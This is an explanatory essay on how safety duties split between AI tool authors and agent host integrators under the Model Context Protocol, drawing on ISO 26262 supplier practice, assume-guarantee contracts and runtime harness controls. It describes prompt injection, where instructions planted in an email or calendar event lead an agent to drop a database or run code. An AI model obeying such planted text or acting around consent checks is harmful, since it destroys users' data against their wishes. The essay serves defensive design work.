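# Splitting safety responsibility between AI tool authors and agent runtime integrators

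## Agent tools, the programs that run them, and where safety duties arise

An AI agent is a language model that can act as well as write. It acts by calling tools, which are functions that other software carries out, such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Whoever writes and publishes a tool is its author. The program that runs the model and forwards its calls is the host, and whoever builds or configures the host is the integrator. Many hosts and tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024, under which authors offer their tools from programs called servers. An author and an integrator may never have dealt with each other, yet the safety of a call can depend on what both did.

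One database server in the official MCP registry offers a tool that deletes an entire database. Its author made the tool ask the user to confirm first, but the host has to relay that question, and some hosts do not. On those hosts the tool deletes the database anyway. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the case, without naming the server, as part of a wider measurement of servers and hosts. It lists four hosts that by default neither relay such questions nor prompt the user themselves before an MCP tool call: Cline, a coding assistant; LibreChat, a chat application; and the OpenAI Agents SDK and Semantic Kernel, two development kits for building agents.

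In this example, the tool and the host both work as designed. A component fails open if it proceeds when a required check cannot run, and fails closed if it refuses to proceed. The drop-database tool fails open, and the host running it has no check at all.

### The path of a tool call

A tool call starts with discovery, when the host requests the server's list of tools. The list gives each tool's name, a description in ordinary language, the inputs it accepts and any labels the author has added. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page, the list may change over time and may vary with the caller's permissions. People can already stop a dangerous call at this stage. The user or an administrator can decline to connect the server, and the server's operator can leave the drop-database tool off the list for callers without the right permission.

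Next, the model uses the tool descriptions and the user's request to pick a tool and fill in its arguments, here the name of a database. The protocol's documentation calls tools "model-controlled" because no person selects the individual call. The model may decline to make a harmful call, but Yao and colleagues do not count that as confirmation, which has to come from outside the model. By the same test, a tool that requires an argument such as "confirm=true" has no real confirmation step, since the model can supply the argument itself.

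At this point the call is still only text, and nothing happens until the host forwards it. The host can block the call under a rule, or hold it, show the user the tool and its arguments, and ask whether to approve or deny it. Once the host forwards the call, nobody can stop it without relying on the tool author's code. The documentation recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny the call.

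Once the call reaches the server, the author's code determines what happens next. The code must validate the inputs and enforce access controls, and it can reject the call with an error or return a request for more input before it finishes. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement of its latest revision, the reply contains the yes-or-no question "Delete 3 files?" The host collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer attached. This gives the user a second chance to stop the call, if the author wrote the question and the host shows it.

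Finally, the server returns a result, which the host passes to the model. By then it is too late to stop a call that dropped a database, but the host can still usefully inspect the result before the model reads it, because text in the result can influence the next call.

### Labels, questions and planted instructions

An author can attach labels, called annotations, to a tool. The Model Context Protocol (2025) schema defines four true-or-false annotations that describe a tool's behaviour, and specifies the value a host should assume when the author omits one.

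| Annotation | Meaning when true | Assumed if absent |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes, beyond merely adding things | True |
| Idempotent | Repeating the call with the same arguments has no further effect | False |
| Open-world | The tool may deal with outside entities, beyond a closed domain | True |

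The destructive and idempotent labels apply only to tools that are not read-only. Deleting a record by its number is typically idempotent, since there is nothing left to delete on a second attempt, while sending a payment typically is not. The Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for programmers, illustrates the open-world label by contrasting web search (open) with access to a memory store (closed).

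By default, a tool without labels counts as potentially destructive, so a host that followed the defaults strictly would treat an unlabelled weather tool the same way as an unlabelled drop-database tool. Labels are also only hints. A server can declare a tool read-only and still delete files with it, so hosts must treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a server they trust. A label written in good faith can still be ambiguous. In a post on annotations, the Model Context Protocol maintainers point out that "external" might mean anything beyond the user's machine or anything beyond a company's network, depending on where the server runs. The meaning of the open-world label, which the tool's author sets, therefore depends partly on a deployment that the author may never see.

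Annotations describe a tool before it is called, while elicitation, the mechanism behind the drop-database question, lets a server ask the user a question during a call. Ordinarily, the server sends a message and a short form through the host. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the host then reports whether the user accepted, declined, or cancelled by closing the dialog without choosing. A second mode directs the user to a web page, so that passwords and payment details never pass through the host. In that mode, "accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page, and the server must find out for itself whether the user completed the steps on the page.

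A server can use elicitation only if the host declares support for it on each request and, since the July 2026 revision, only while the server is processing a request from the host. Without that declaration, the server cannot send the question. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires a server to return an error when processing a request requires a capability that the host has not declared. The drop-database tool would therefore have to refuse if the operation required confirmation, but under the protocol the tool's author decides whether it does. An author who considers the question a courtesy can skip it and still comply. Yao and colleagues therefore read the specification as not specifying whether a server should proceed or refuse when the host cannot ask.

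This matters more because models sometimes call destructive tools when users don't want them to. A model may misread its task. It may also be subject to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against the user's wishes. Language models cannot reliably separate their user's instructions from those an attacker has planted. In a demonstration described in the maintainers' post, researchers put malicious text into the description of a Google Calendar event, and an MCP calendar server delivered that text to the model. The attack was dangerous because a separate tool could run code on the user's machine. The calendar server worked as intended by returning the event's text. Yao and colleagues likewise assume that the server and host are both honest. Duties are harder to divide in this case because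 none of the parties who might hold them is malicious.

### What each side can see and control

The tool's author is in the best position to know what the code does, such as whether a deletion is permanent, whether the tool takes a backup first, and what happens when an argument is empty. During a call, however, the author's server receives little beyond the call itself. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes this a design principle. Servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or look into other servers, and the full history stays with the host. This helps privacy, but it also means that the drop-database tool receives the name of a database without the reason for deleting it. The request may have come from the user or from a stranger's email.

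The host holds the conversation, manages permissions and controls which servers are connected. It can therefore detect when a session combines a tool that reads strangers' messages with one that runs code, a danger that neither tool's author could see from their own server alone. But the host usually can't see how a tool works internally. It receives a name, a description, an input format and perhaps some labels, all supplied by the tool's author. An integrator could read an open-source server's code before connecting it, but a remote server's code may not be available.

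The server also cannot detect whether the host has already asked the user. A call the user approved can look identical to one the host sent without asking. The author cannot safely rely on a list of hosts known to prompt, because a host reports its own name, the protocol does not verify it, and the specification advises against using it for security decisions. Adding a question to the server makes users of careful hosts answer twice, but without it users of careless hosts are never asked. Even if the server does ask, it cannot verify that an "accept" returned by the host came from the user, unless the author has set up a separate channel, such as a web approval page where the user answers the server directly.

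There are too many agent tools for anyone to test every pairing of tool and host in advance. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a UK AI Security Institute study, counted 177,436 tools on 19,388 public MCP servers, using data from GitHub and the Smithery registry. The number of tools was about 4,888 in January 2025 and grew 36-fold by February 2026, when the count ends. The count excludes private tools.

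The mix of tools has also shifted. Stein used a language model to sort them into tools that read data, analyse it, or act on something outside the agent. The action tools' share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, and the number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. The download figures cover only 3,854 of the servers and count installations rather than calls, and Stein credits each installation to every tool on the server. They are therefore better evidence of what developers are trying out than of how often an agent deletes or pays for something.

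Tool authors vary widely, and some may not know their own code well. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Stripe hold only 8,469 of the tools but account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads. A duty that a payments company can easily carry may be too much for a hobbyist. Stein also found traces of AI coding assistants in 62% of the servers that appeared in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025. People who publish code that an assistant largely wrote may know it less well than if they had written it themselves.

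### Three questions inside "responsibility"

Suppose the tool has deleted the database and the user asks who was responsible. The user could be asking who should have made sure that a person approved the deletion. Either side could have done this. The author could have made the tool refuse the deletion on any host that cannot relay a request for approval, or the integrator could have set the host to prompt before destructive calls.

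A dispute over responsibility could also be about who should have verified that the precaution worked. Anyone who read the drop-database tool's code would have found the precaution, but nobody had checked whether its question reached a person on the host in use. An author who tests a tool on ten hosts still doesn't know whether the question will reach a person on another. An integrator can connect the server to a scratch database, call the tool and watch for a prompt, which is a simple test if the integrator knows which servers the host will run. Often the user adds the server, long after the host's maker has finished work. By configuring the host, the user becomes an integrator, probably without realising that there is anything to check.

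Or the user may want to know who pays for the loss. It falls first on whoever needed the data, but a contract or a court may shift it to someone else, who may not be the party who could most easily have prevented it. For example, a company might promise to compensate its customers for anything its agent destroys, even though the agent runs tools whose code the company has never read and cannot change.

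People often answer one of these questions and assume that settles the others. The protocol's architecture assigns enforcement of consent requirements to the host, which helps answer who should take the precaution. That does not mean the host's maker must test every server a user might add, or owes anyone a database.

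## How carmakers and suppliers divide safety work on parts built without a known vehicle

The drop-database tool's author relied on hosts to pass a question to the user, and nobody checked whether the host in use did so. Makers of automotive chips and software also build parts for customers they may never have met, but their industry has a procedure for writing down such assumptions and checking them. It comes from ISO 26262, the international standard for functional safety in road vehicles. Functional safety means protecting people from malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems.

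The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the second and current edition of *Road vehicles — Functional safety* in December 2018. Part 10 is a guide to the other parts, and its Clause 9 covers the safety element out of context (SEooC), a safety-related part that a supplier develops without a specific vehicle in mind. The clause numbers may change in the third edition, which is in preparation. Omnex, a training consultancy, forecasts in its *Automotive Standards Update* (2026) that ISO will publish it in the second quarter of 2028.

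No law requires compliance with the standard as such. According to *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from ZVEI, the German electrical and electronic manufacturers' association, a carmaker can get a vehicle approved without complying, but most contracts with electronics suppliers require compliance. A supplier who ignores the standard is therefore probably in breach of contract.

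### Why no part is safe on its own

A steering column lock stops a thief from steering a parked car. If it engages while the car is moving, the driver can't steer either. In an example from ZVEI, the lock's software engages it only at zero speed, and another control unit sends the speed over the vehicle's network. If that unit wrongly reports zero, the lock software can work as designed and still lock the wheel on a motorway. If the unit wrongly reports that a parked car is moving, the steering stays unlocked, which does no harm.

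Under ZVEI's remedy, the lock software must check that the speed message has arrived intact before it accepts a speed of zero. The software's developer can add this check alone, but other parties must ensure that the rest of the vehicle supplies a speed signal that meets the strictest safety level.

Engineers set the safety level through a hazard analysis of the vehicle function. They rate each hazardous event by how badly it could hurt people, how often people are in a situation where it could hurt them, and whether the driver or others could still control the outcome. These ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D. Every event with an ASIL also gets a safety goal. In ISO's example, the hazard is an airbag going off without a crash, and the goal is that it deploys only in a crash that calls for it. A designer could meet this goal with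 two independent accelerometers and two independent firing circuits, and both circuits must close before the bag inflates.

None of these ratings makes sense for a chip on its own, which has no driver and no traffic around it. For the same reason, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2012), the earlier edition of the guide, says that assessors can judge functional safety only for the complete vehicle function, so an assessment at a supplier's premises has a limited scope and feeds into the carmaker's final one. Lassen, writing from the chipmaker's side in *Failure Mode Effect Diagnostics Analysis*, likewise says that no single component can make a system compliant.

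Suppliers can't wait until they know the vehicle to start safety work. They recover the cost of a microcontroller or a piece of communication software by selling it unmodified for many different systems, some of which nobody has designed when the part goes on sale. ISO 26262 lets the supplier develop such a part as a safety element out of context (SEooC), doing as much of the safety work as possible beforehand and leaving a precise list of what remains.

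### From an imagined vehicle to a safety manual

The supplier starts by assuming a scope that would suit a plausible customer, meaning what the part will do and what will surround it. It then assumes the hazards to which the part could contribute, along with safety goals and an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), and derives requirements for the part from the goals. As in any other safety development, the supplier then designs the part, tests it against the requirements with the rigour that the assumed ASIL demands, and assembles a safety case, an argument with evidence that the part meets those requirements.

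The supplier gives customers the results in a safety manual, which contains two kinds of assumption that are easy to confuse. The assumed safety requirements describe what the part will do, such as detecting a certain fault within a certain time. The assumptions of use describe the conditions the part needs, such as a stable power supply or a processor that responds to its alarms, and the supplier vouches for the part meeting its safety requirements only where those conditions hold.

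The integrator must then verify that the assumed requirements match the ones it has derived for the actual vehicle, and ensure that the vehicle fulfils the assumptions of use. ZVEI treats both as mandatory and leaves the integrator responsible for showing that the part and everything around it together meet the vehicle's safety goals. Microchip's *Designs Targeting ISO 26262 Compliance Part One* has the integrator verify assumptions twice, once against the design documents and again during integration and testing. The second check can show, for example, that a relay's switching time differs from its specification.

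If an assumption is false, the integrator analyses the impact before anyone changes anything, because the mismatch may not matter in this vehicle. If it does matter, ZVEI's options are to reject the part or add safety measures. Šljivo and colleagues at Mälardalen University in Sweden list more specific options. The integrator can redesign the system, add a wrapper that converts the part's signals to a compatible format, or have the part itself modified or replaced. Sometimes only the safety argument needs to change, for example when the integrator can prove that a different precaution has the same effect. ZVEI requires a justification for every departure from the manual.

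Part 10 is informative, meaning that it explains but is not binding. An integrator who skips a step in Clause 9 does not automatically violate the standard, but will struggle to show an assessor that the vehicle meets the standard's binding parts.

### One chipmaker's safety manual

Microchip, an American chipmaker, publishes a safety manual for a family of chips that generate clock signals, the regular pulses that keep other electronics in step. Microchip's *Assumed Safety Goals* lists automated driving and audio as possible uses, so the company cannot know whether a missing pulse would interrupt music or disable a sensor the car uses to steer. It assumes that the chips must deliver stable and accurate signals, and it analyses two types of failure: a signal with the wrong properties, such as a drifting frequency, and no signal at all.

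The chip contains monitors for these failures. One checks the phase-locked loop, a circuit that keeps the output in step with a reference oscillator. If the loop loses its lock, the chip records this in a status register, a small memory location that another processor can read. The chip may do nothing more unless the integrator has arranged it. In its *System-level Hardware Safety Requirements*, Microchip assumes that the integrator has connected the chip to a processor that will read the status as needed. Under its *System-level Software Safety Requirements*, the integrator's code must monitor the registers, act on any fault and return to a safe state.

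Microchip's *Diagnostic Mechanisms* suggests how often to run each check and recommends rebooting the chip as a first response to a lost lock, but leaves both decisions to the integrator. The chip can respond to some faults by itself. For example, it can switch to a backup reference clock when the main one fails, if the integrator has configured it to.

| Matter | Microchip's part | The integrator's part |
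|---|---|---|
| Power and wiring | States the permitted supply voltage, 1.71 to 1.89 volts | Designs a supply that stays within it and wires the clock lines correctly |
| Detecting a fault | Builds monitors and status registers into the chip | Connects a processor, reads the registers and decides how often |
| Responding to a fault | Suggests a first response and offers some automatic ones | Chooses the response and brings the system to a safe state |
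| Time available | Sets no figure, since it depends on the application | Defines how long the vehicle can tolerate the fault |
| Failure rates | Calculates them on the assumption that the integrator has done all of the above | Re-estimates them if an assumption fails and nothing replaces it |

The last row gives the integrator a reason to read the manual. If an integrator does not meet an assumption, Microchip allows it to show that an alternative works similarly well, or that the issue is irrelevant, for example because the vehicle does not use that module of the chip. If it can show neither, it must estimate how much the failure rate rises. If it does none of these, Microchip's failure analysis is no longer valid for that vehicle, and the integrator loses the evidence it bought the part for.

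Even an integrator who does everything on the list gets limited assurance. Microchip rates the achievable coverage of the lost-lock check at 90%, so about a tenth of the relevant failures could still escape it. The manual focuses on ASIL B. Microchip's *Integration into a Safety-related System* describes the chips as "safety ready" and the company's development process as "quality-managed", which seems a weaker claim than saying the chips were developed to a particular ASIL.

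### When the customer is known

Carmakers often order a part for a particular vehicle, so the supplier does not have to guess about the vehicle. For these projects, Clause 5 of Part 8 of the standard sets the rules for a development interface agreement, in which the customer and supplier divide the safety work. In ISO (2018), subclause 5.4.3 covers planning the joint work, and other subclauses cover choosing the supplier, carrying out the work, assessing it, and looking after the product during production and service.

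Fraunhofer, the German research organisation, lists what the agreement has to contain. Each company names a safety manager. The two companies then record which activities and processes each will carry out, which documents and other information they will exchange, and which departments or people are responsible. They also record the safety targets, including the ASIL, and the tools and supporting processes they will use. In practice, many companies reduce this to a table of documents with a name beside each, which shows who writes what but little about how the two designs depend on each other.

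A carmaker has such an agreement with its direct supplier, which has another with the supplier below it. The agreement also settles which documents the customer may review when it assesses the supplier's work. A company that builds a brake controller to order for a carmaker may buy its clock chip off the shelf, which makes it both a supplier under an agreement and an integrator under a safety manual. If the company can't fulfil one of the chip's assumptions by itself, for example because it concerns the temperature under the bonnet, it has to pass the requirement up to the carmaker.

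With a development interface agreement, the supplier can ask about that temperature before it designs anything. The supplier of an SEooC has to choose a temperature range and publish it, and learns that the range is wrong only if a customer complains.

### A relay that is too slow

This example and its numbers are illustrative. A fault in an electric motor controller makes the motor push when it should not, which becomes dangerous in this vehicle after 50 milliseconds (ms). Microchip's *Mission Profile* makes the system designer responsible for defining this limit, called the fault-tolerant time interval, because it depends on the application. The supplier's monitoring chip detects the fault within 20 ms. In the chip's safety manual, the supplier assumes that the vehicle will reach a safe state within 25 ms of the alarm, for a total of 45 ms.

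The integrator has chosen a relay that takes 40 ms to disconnect the motor, 15 ms longer than the supplier assumed. The vehicle now needs 20 + 40 = 60 ms to get from fault to safe state, which is 10 ms too long. Because the supplier had left 5 ms to spare, a 30 ms relay would still meet the deadline. An impact analysis should identify this option, since a 30 ms relay may be a good deal cheaper than a 25 ms one.

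ISO 26262 divides safety work but does not set prices. The table assumes that each company initially pays for changes to its own product, and that a contract may shift the cost.

| Remedy | Time from fault to safe state | Who pays at first |
|---|---|---|
| Fit a relay that opens in 25 ms | 45 ms | The integrator, on every vehicle |
| Redesign the chip to detect the fault in 10 ms | 50 ms | The supplier, for the redesign, new tests and a new manual |
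| Use software to cut the motor's power within 15 ms of the alarm, before the relay opens | 35 ms | The integrator, mostly once, for development and testing |
| Buy another company's chip that detects the fault in 8 ms | 48 ms | The integrator, for repeating the integration; the first supplier loses the sale |
| Prove that the fault is harmless in this vehicle for 70 ms | 60 ms, against a new limit of 70 ms | The integrator, for analysis and vehicle tests |

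The software remedy works only if the motor is safe with its power cut and the relay still closed. The last remedy, allowing a longer time limit, changes no hardware and is the most open to abuse. How long a vehicle can tolerate a fault depends on its physical behavior, so the need to keep a slow relay doesn't justify a new limit, though better measurements may.

The company whose design broke the assumption may not be the one that can fix the problem most cheaply. Suppose a faster relay would add €2 to each of the carmaker's 300,000 vehicles, or €600,000 in total. If the supplier could speed up its chip for €400,000, the redesign would be cheaper overall, and the supplier could also sell the faster chip to others. But the supplier stated its assumption clearly and has no obvious duty to pay for a redesign to suit a relay it didn't choose, so the integrator would have to offer it money. Under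 a development interface agreement, the two companies could have divided the 50 ms between them before either had built anything.

With chips like Microchip's, the supplier may not fully control even the 20 ms. If the integrator's code reads the status register every 10 ms, a fault recorded there can go unread for almost 10 ms. An integrator that needs a faster response might start by reading the register more often.

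### The same logic as a contract

The supplier of the monitoring chip has made a conditional promise: if the vehicle reaches a safe state within 25 ms of the alarm, the whole sequence will take no more than 50 ms. Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee contract and write it as a pair (A, G), for the assumption and the guarantee. The notation treats each as a set of behaviours, where a behaviour is one complete course of events. A contains the behaviours in which the assumption holds, and G those in which the guarantee holds. Let M be the behaviours that the part allows. The part meets its contract if

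M ∩ A ⊆ G

or in words, if every behaviour that the part allows, and in which the assumption holds, is one in which the guarantee holds too. The supplier can establish this without knowing the vehicle.

Now let E be the behaviours that the actual surroundings of the part allow. The integrator has to show that E ⊆ A, meaning that the surroundings never break the assumption. It then follows that

E ∩ M ⊆ G

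because any behaviour in both E and M is also in A, and everything in both M and A is in G. Each company has proved one thing about its own product, and the guarantee holds for the combination.

In the relay example, a behaviour consists of two times, d for detection and r for reaching the safe state after the alarm. M contains the behaviours with d ≤ 20, A those with r ≤ 25, and G those with d + r ≤ 50. The part meets its contract because d + r can't exceed 45 when the limits in M and A both hold. The integrator's relay has r = 40, which exceeds the limit of 25 in A, so the integrator can't rely on the guarantee.

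A vehicle can violate the supplier's assumption and still be safe. With r = 28, the relay would still violate the assumption, but the total would be at most 48 ms. The supplier could have published r ≤ 30 without weakening its guarantee. A cautious supplier that requires more than it needs makes integrators reject or rework safe combinations.

The guarantee also has to suit the vehicle. If the fault becomes dangerous after 30 ms in another vehicle, people may get hurt even though both companies fulfil the contract. The integrator must therefore also prove that G ⊆ R, where R contains the behaviours that meet this vehicle's own requirement. This is ZVEI's first comparison, between assumed and actual safety requirements, and E ⊆ A is its second.

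The formula also lets a supplier make any part meet its contract by assuming enough. In the extreme case, no behaviour satisfies the assumption, so A is empty and M ∩ A ⊆ G is true however bad the part is. A less extreme supplier might assume that the vehicle detects the fault by itself. The formula cannot rule this out because it does not distinguish reasonable assumptions from unreasonable ones. Customers can reject such a part after reading its manual, and a standard can set a minimum for what the part itself must do.

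A part with many customers also has to meet different needs in different vehicles. Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues address this in *Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* by separating strong contracts from weak ones. The assumptions of a strong contract must hold in every system that uses the part. A weak contract offers an additional guarantee to systems that satisfy further assumptions, and other systems can use the part without that guarantee.

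They tried the method on software that moves a wheel loader's lifting arm to a preset position. They developed the software once and then integrated it into two machines, a giant loader for closed construction sites and a small one that often works in public places. One strong contract requires the integrator to set a speed limit of no more than 20 km/h, above which the software is guaranteed to switch itself off. The limit is 20 km/h on the giant loader, whose arm moves slowly, and 10 km/h on the small one. Another requires a timer that stops the software if lifting takes too long, since there may be a hydraulic leak. The timer must run for between 1 and 1.2 times the arm's longest normal lifting time, which is around 10 seconds on the giant loader and around 5 on the small one.

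One weak contract covers precision. It guarantees that the arm will stop within 0.04 radians, or about 2.3 degrees, of its target if the angle sensor is accurate to 0.02 radians, the arm's movement is accurate to 0.01, and the stored position adds no error. The small loader works near bystanders and must stop this precisely, so the researchers gave it a better sensor and a code that detects errors in the stored position. The giant loader doesn't satisfy the assumptions and doesn't have to, because it works in a closed site, where an imprecise stop affects quality but not safety. Even on the small loader, the researchers left another weak contract unfulfilled because it required the sensor and the stored position never to give a wrong value, which would have been too expensive to achieve.

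With a single list of assumptions, the supplier would have had to either hold the giant loader to a level of precision it doesn't need or withhold a useful guarantee from the small one. However, this was a demonstration in which the same researchers wrote the contracts and did the integration. They did not measure whether engineers at two separate companies would make fewer mistakes this way.

### Vague, numerous and missing assumptions

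Soon after the first edition appeared, *Safety Element out of Context* (Schneider, Brandstaetter et al., 2012) criticised the SEooC, arguing that dividing requirements by assumption is inherently ambiguous, which makes it hard to allocate responsibility along the supply chain. Published assumptions partly support this. Texas Instruments, another chipmaker, has one assumption that specifies how to connect pin 7 of a chip, which an engineer can verify with a circuit diagram. But the list begins with the assumption that the integrator will follow all requirements in the component's data sheet. This protects the supplier if it has forgotten something and gives the integrator little idea of what matters most.

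Microchip's manual has a subtler flaw, an ambiguous assumption of use. Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* uses "shall" for a binding duty and "should" for a recommendation. Integrators "shall" fulfil all assumptions of use, but the one about power supplies is that they "should have proper bypass caps", the small capacitors that steady the voltage. An integrator could fairly wonder whether the capacitors are compulsory and which ones count as proper.

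One response is to write assumptions as contracts with numbers, as in the relay example, so that a computer can do some of the checking. Šljivo and colleagues favour this but concede that it isn't practical to express all safety-relevant information formally, so people must still review part of every contract by hand. Automatic checking also requires someone to write contracts for the rest of the vehicle. Using numbers does at least expose vague assumptions, since nobody can turn "proper" into a number without deciding what it means.

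A careful supplier may also write more assumptions than its customers can easily handle. ZVEI warns that people considering an SEooC can easily overlook the effort of integrating it. A part built for many customers also contains functions that any one of them doesn't need, and the integrator must make sure these stay inactive. Removing them would create a special version and lose the benefit of using a part that the supplier has qualified for many projects. ZVEI suggests monitoring the program's flow while it runs, or using test coverage to confirm that the application calls only the functions it should. The defence of long lists is that integrators can shorten them. Microchip describes its requirements as a superset, from which the integrator may drop any it can show to be irrelevant. But showing this also takes work, and the integrator knows the part less well than the supplier does.

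Unwritten assumptions are harder to deal with. Šljivo and colleagues give the example of two software components with timing guarantees. One supplier measured its component's timing with a particular compiler configuration and recorded this as an assumption, but the other supplier did not mention the compiler. The two contracts may appear compatible, although the second guarantee may depend on a setting that the integrator has changed. Comparing documents can't reveal a condition that none of them records. Integration testing might, which is a good reason for the second round of verification, but tests only find problems in the situations that engineers think to try. Engineers must also recheck all of the part's contracts after any change to the part or the system design.

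### Parts that contain AI

ISO 26262 covers malfunctions but not nominal performance, which is how well a system does its job when it isn't malfunctioning. This suits relays and clock chips better than machine learning, because an image-recognition model may overlook a pedestrian in a carnival costume even when its software runs as built and its hardware works.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI safety in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024, covers insufficient performance as well as malfunction. A developer has to derive safety requirements for the AI component, check whether the training data are good and complete enough, and design the surrounding system to limit the effects of wrong outputs. The developer then has to make an explicit safety argument and support it with test results.

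A supplier who sells a trained model to carmakers it has not met would have to add a new kind of assumption of use. Besides voltages and response times, the safety manual would have to describe the conditions in which the model works, such as camera height, weather and road type. An integrator can measure a relay's 40 ms response time in an afternoon. It is much harder to establish that the streets in a new market resemble the training images, and that can change after the cars are on the road.

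ISO 26262, the main standard, does not yet fully cover machine learning. In *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*, the consultancy Kugler Maag expects the third edition to align with PAS 8800, adapt the software requirements in Part 6 to machine learning and add guidelines on training data. In 2026 Omnex still listed the validation of machine learning among the gaps for the committees to close, citing training data and neural networks whose behaviour drifts.

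## The view that the host should carry the duty

One view is that whoever builds or configures an AI agent's host should carry the main safety duty for its tools. A carmaker similarly has to show that the whole vehicle is safe, whoever built the parts, and the host is the agent's nearest equivalent to the vehicle.

Every tool call passes through the host, so a check there covers all the tools at once. It protects the user even from carelessly built servers, while a server's own checks cover only its own tools. The Model Context Protocol's designers have kept the host in this position as they add features. Servers can now supply small interactive pages for the host to display, and the protocol's maintainers explained before the July 2026 release that anything a user does on such a page goes through the same consent path as a direct tool call.

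The host is also the only party that sees the conversation, the permissions granted and the other tools in the session. Suppose a user asks an agent to delete old test databases, and an email it reads during the task contains a planted instruction to delete the customer database too. Even if the host can't tell that the instruction to delete the customer database came from the email, it can show the database's name to the user, who probably can.

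A rule that tools must ask before deleting will mostly bind careful authors, and hostile ones will ignore it. A check in the host doesn't depend on the author's goodwill, as long as the host doesn't rely on the author's labels. Under the design principles of the Model Context Protocol, servers should be "extremely easy to build", while hosts handle the complicated coordination. A hobbyist can then publish a useful tool without designing a consent system.

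### What the protocol requires and what it recommends

The Model Context Protocol specification, however, sets stricter requirements for servers than for hosts. It uses the capitalised words MUST and SHOULD as Internet standards do. MUST marks an absolute requirement for conforming software, while SHOULD marks a strong recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences. The version of 28 July 2026 divides the duties for tools as follows, where "client" means the host's side of a connection:

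| Duty | Who has it | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Validate all inputs to a tool | Server | MUST |
| Control who can use the tool | Server | MUST |
| Limit how often anyone can call it | Server | MUST |
| Sanitise its outputs | Server | MUST |
| Treat annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted | Client | MUST |
| Ask the user to confirm sensitive operations | Client | SHOULD |
| Show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server | Client | SHOULD |
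| Check results before passing them to the model | Client | SHOULD |
| Set time limits on calls and keep a log of them | Client | SHOULD |

None of the server's four duties concerns what the user wants. When the planted email leads the model to drop the customer database, the name is valid, the user's account has the right to delete it, a single deletion is within any sensible rate limit, and the reply is a harmless confirmation. The server therefore deletes the database while doing everything the specification requires of it.

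The client therefore has to decide which servers to trust, and so whose labels it may rely on, and which operations are sensitive enough to ask the user about. The specification's page on tools defines neither "trusted" nor "sensitive". Asking the user is also only a SHOULD, so a host can treat every label as untrusted, forward every call without asking, and still conform if its developer had a good reason.

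The overview of the previous version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) states more strongly that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool", and a mid-July 2026 draft of the overview kept the wording. But this "must" is in lower case, and by the usual convention only the capitalised word creates a formal requirement. The draft also acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce the principle.

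Anyone who wants hosts to carry the duty could start by capitalising that word. But an agent that runs overnight has nobody to ask. A workable rule might require its host to refuse sensitive calls unless the operator has authorised them beforehand. Somebody would have to define "sensitive", and the protocol still couldn't enforce the rule, but customers could hold a host's maker to a clear standard.

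### Responsibility runs downstream

In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) argues from a general principle about control that the host is responsible. He uses Promise Theory, a method for analysing systems whose parts make their own decisions. A promise here is any signal of what a part will do, including the shape of a door handle. The theory's basic rule is that no agent can promise anything on behalf of another, so a tool's author can promise what the tool will do, but not what a host will do with it.

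Burgess derives from this a "Downstream Principle", under which whoever receives something decides whether to accept it and is responsible for that choice. He compares this to a thrown ball, which the catcher can always let drop, even though people tend to think the thrower decides whether it is caught.

In the drop-database case, the model recommends a deletion. The host is downstream of the model, so it is responsible for acting on the recommendation, however bad. When the host sends the call, the tool is downstream and is responsible for allowing it. The result then returns to the host, which must determine whether it is reliable. If the tool falsely reports that it made a backup, Burgess holds the host responsible for rejecting the report. He gives the host the "ultimate responsibility to shield the end user from harm" and requires it to clean up any damage to third parties.

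The middle step is awkward for this conclusion because the tool receives the request to delete and so, on Burgess's own principle, is responsible for accepting it. He replies in effect that tools can typically refuse requests only to a limited extent, and that users have already agreed to use the tool at their own risk. But the drop-database tool could have refused, because the host's request shows whether the host can relay a question to the user.

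Burgess also leaves some responsibility upstream. Serious bugs remain the provider's problem whatever the terms of use, and negligence by any party can shift the blame towards that party. He gives the end user the final responsibility for choosing to use the whole arrangement, so if being downstream were enough to assign blame, the person who lost the database would be to blame for trusting the host. Defenders of a host duty therefore need another reason to place it on the host rather than the user. The most plausible is that the host's maker can build a check and most users can't. Courts may also reason quite differently, since product liability law often places liability upstream, on the maker.

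### Safety as a runtime contract

Burgess does not explain how a host could tell that a tool's report of a backup is false. Ng, Han and colleagues (2026) suggest a way in *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract*. They argue that developers should enforce safety in the harness while the agent runs, because training alone cannot make a model reliably safe. The harness, which largely corresponds to the host, is the software around a model that connects it to the world, including permission systems, logs and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can reach).

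The preventive side of the contract requires every action to pass through the harness, which refuses by default and escalates whatever it doesn't recognise. In one example, an agent fixing a bug may read files, edit them and run tests freely, but needs a person's approval to delete files, publish code or fetch something from the Internet. The evidential side requires the harness to accept that a task is done only with proof it can check without relying on the model, such as a fresh run of the tests. To check a claim that a database change is reversible, the harness could replay the change against a saved copy.

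Ng and colleagues also argue that a host can combine such checks. Running the monitors together enforces all their rules if each one watches a separate set of events. When monitors share events, proving this requires assume-guarantee reasoning, as in the relay example, and the verification work can grow exponentially.

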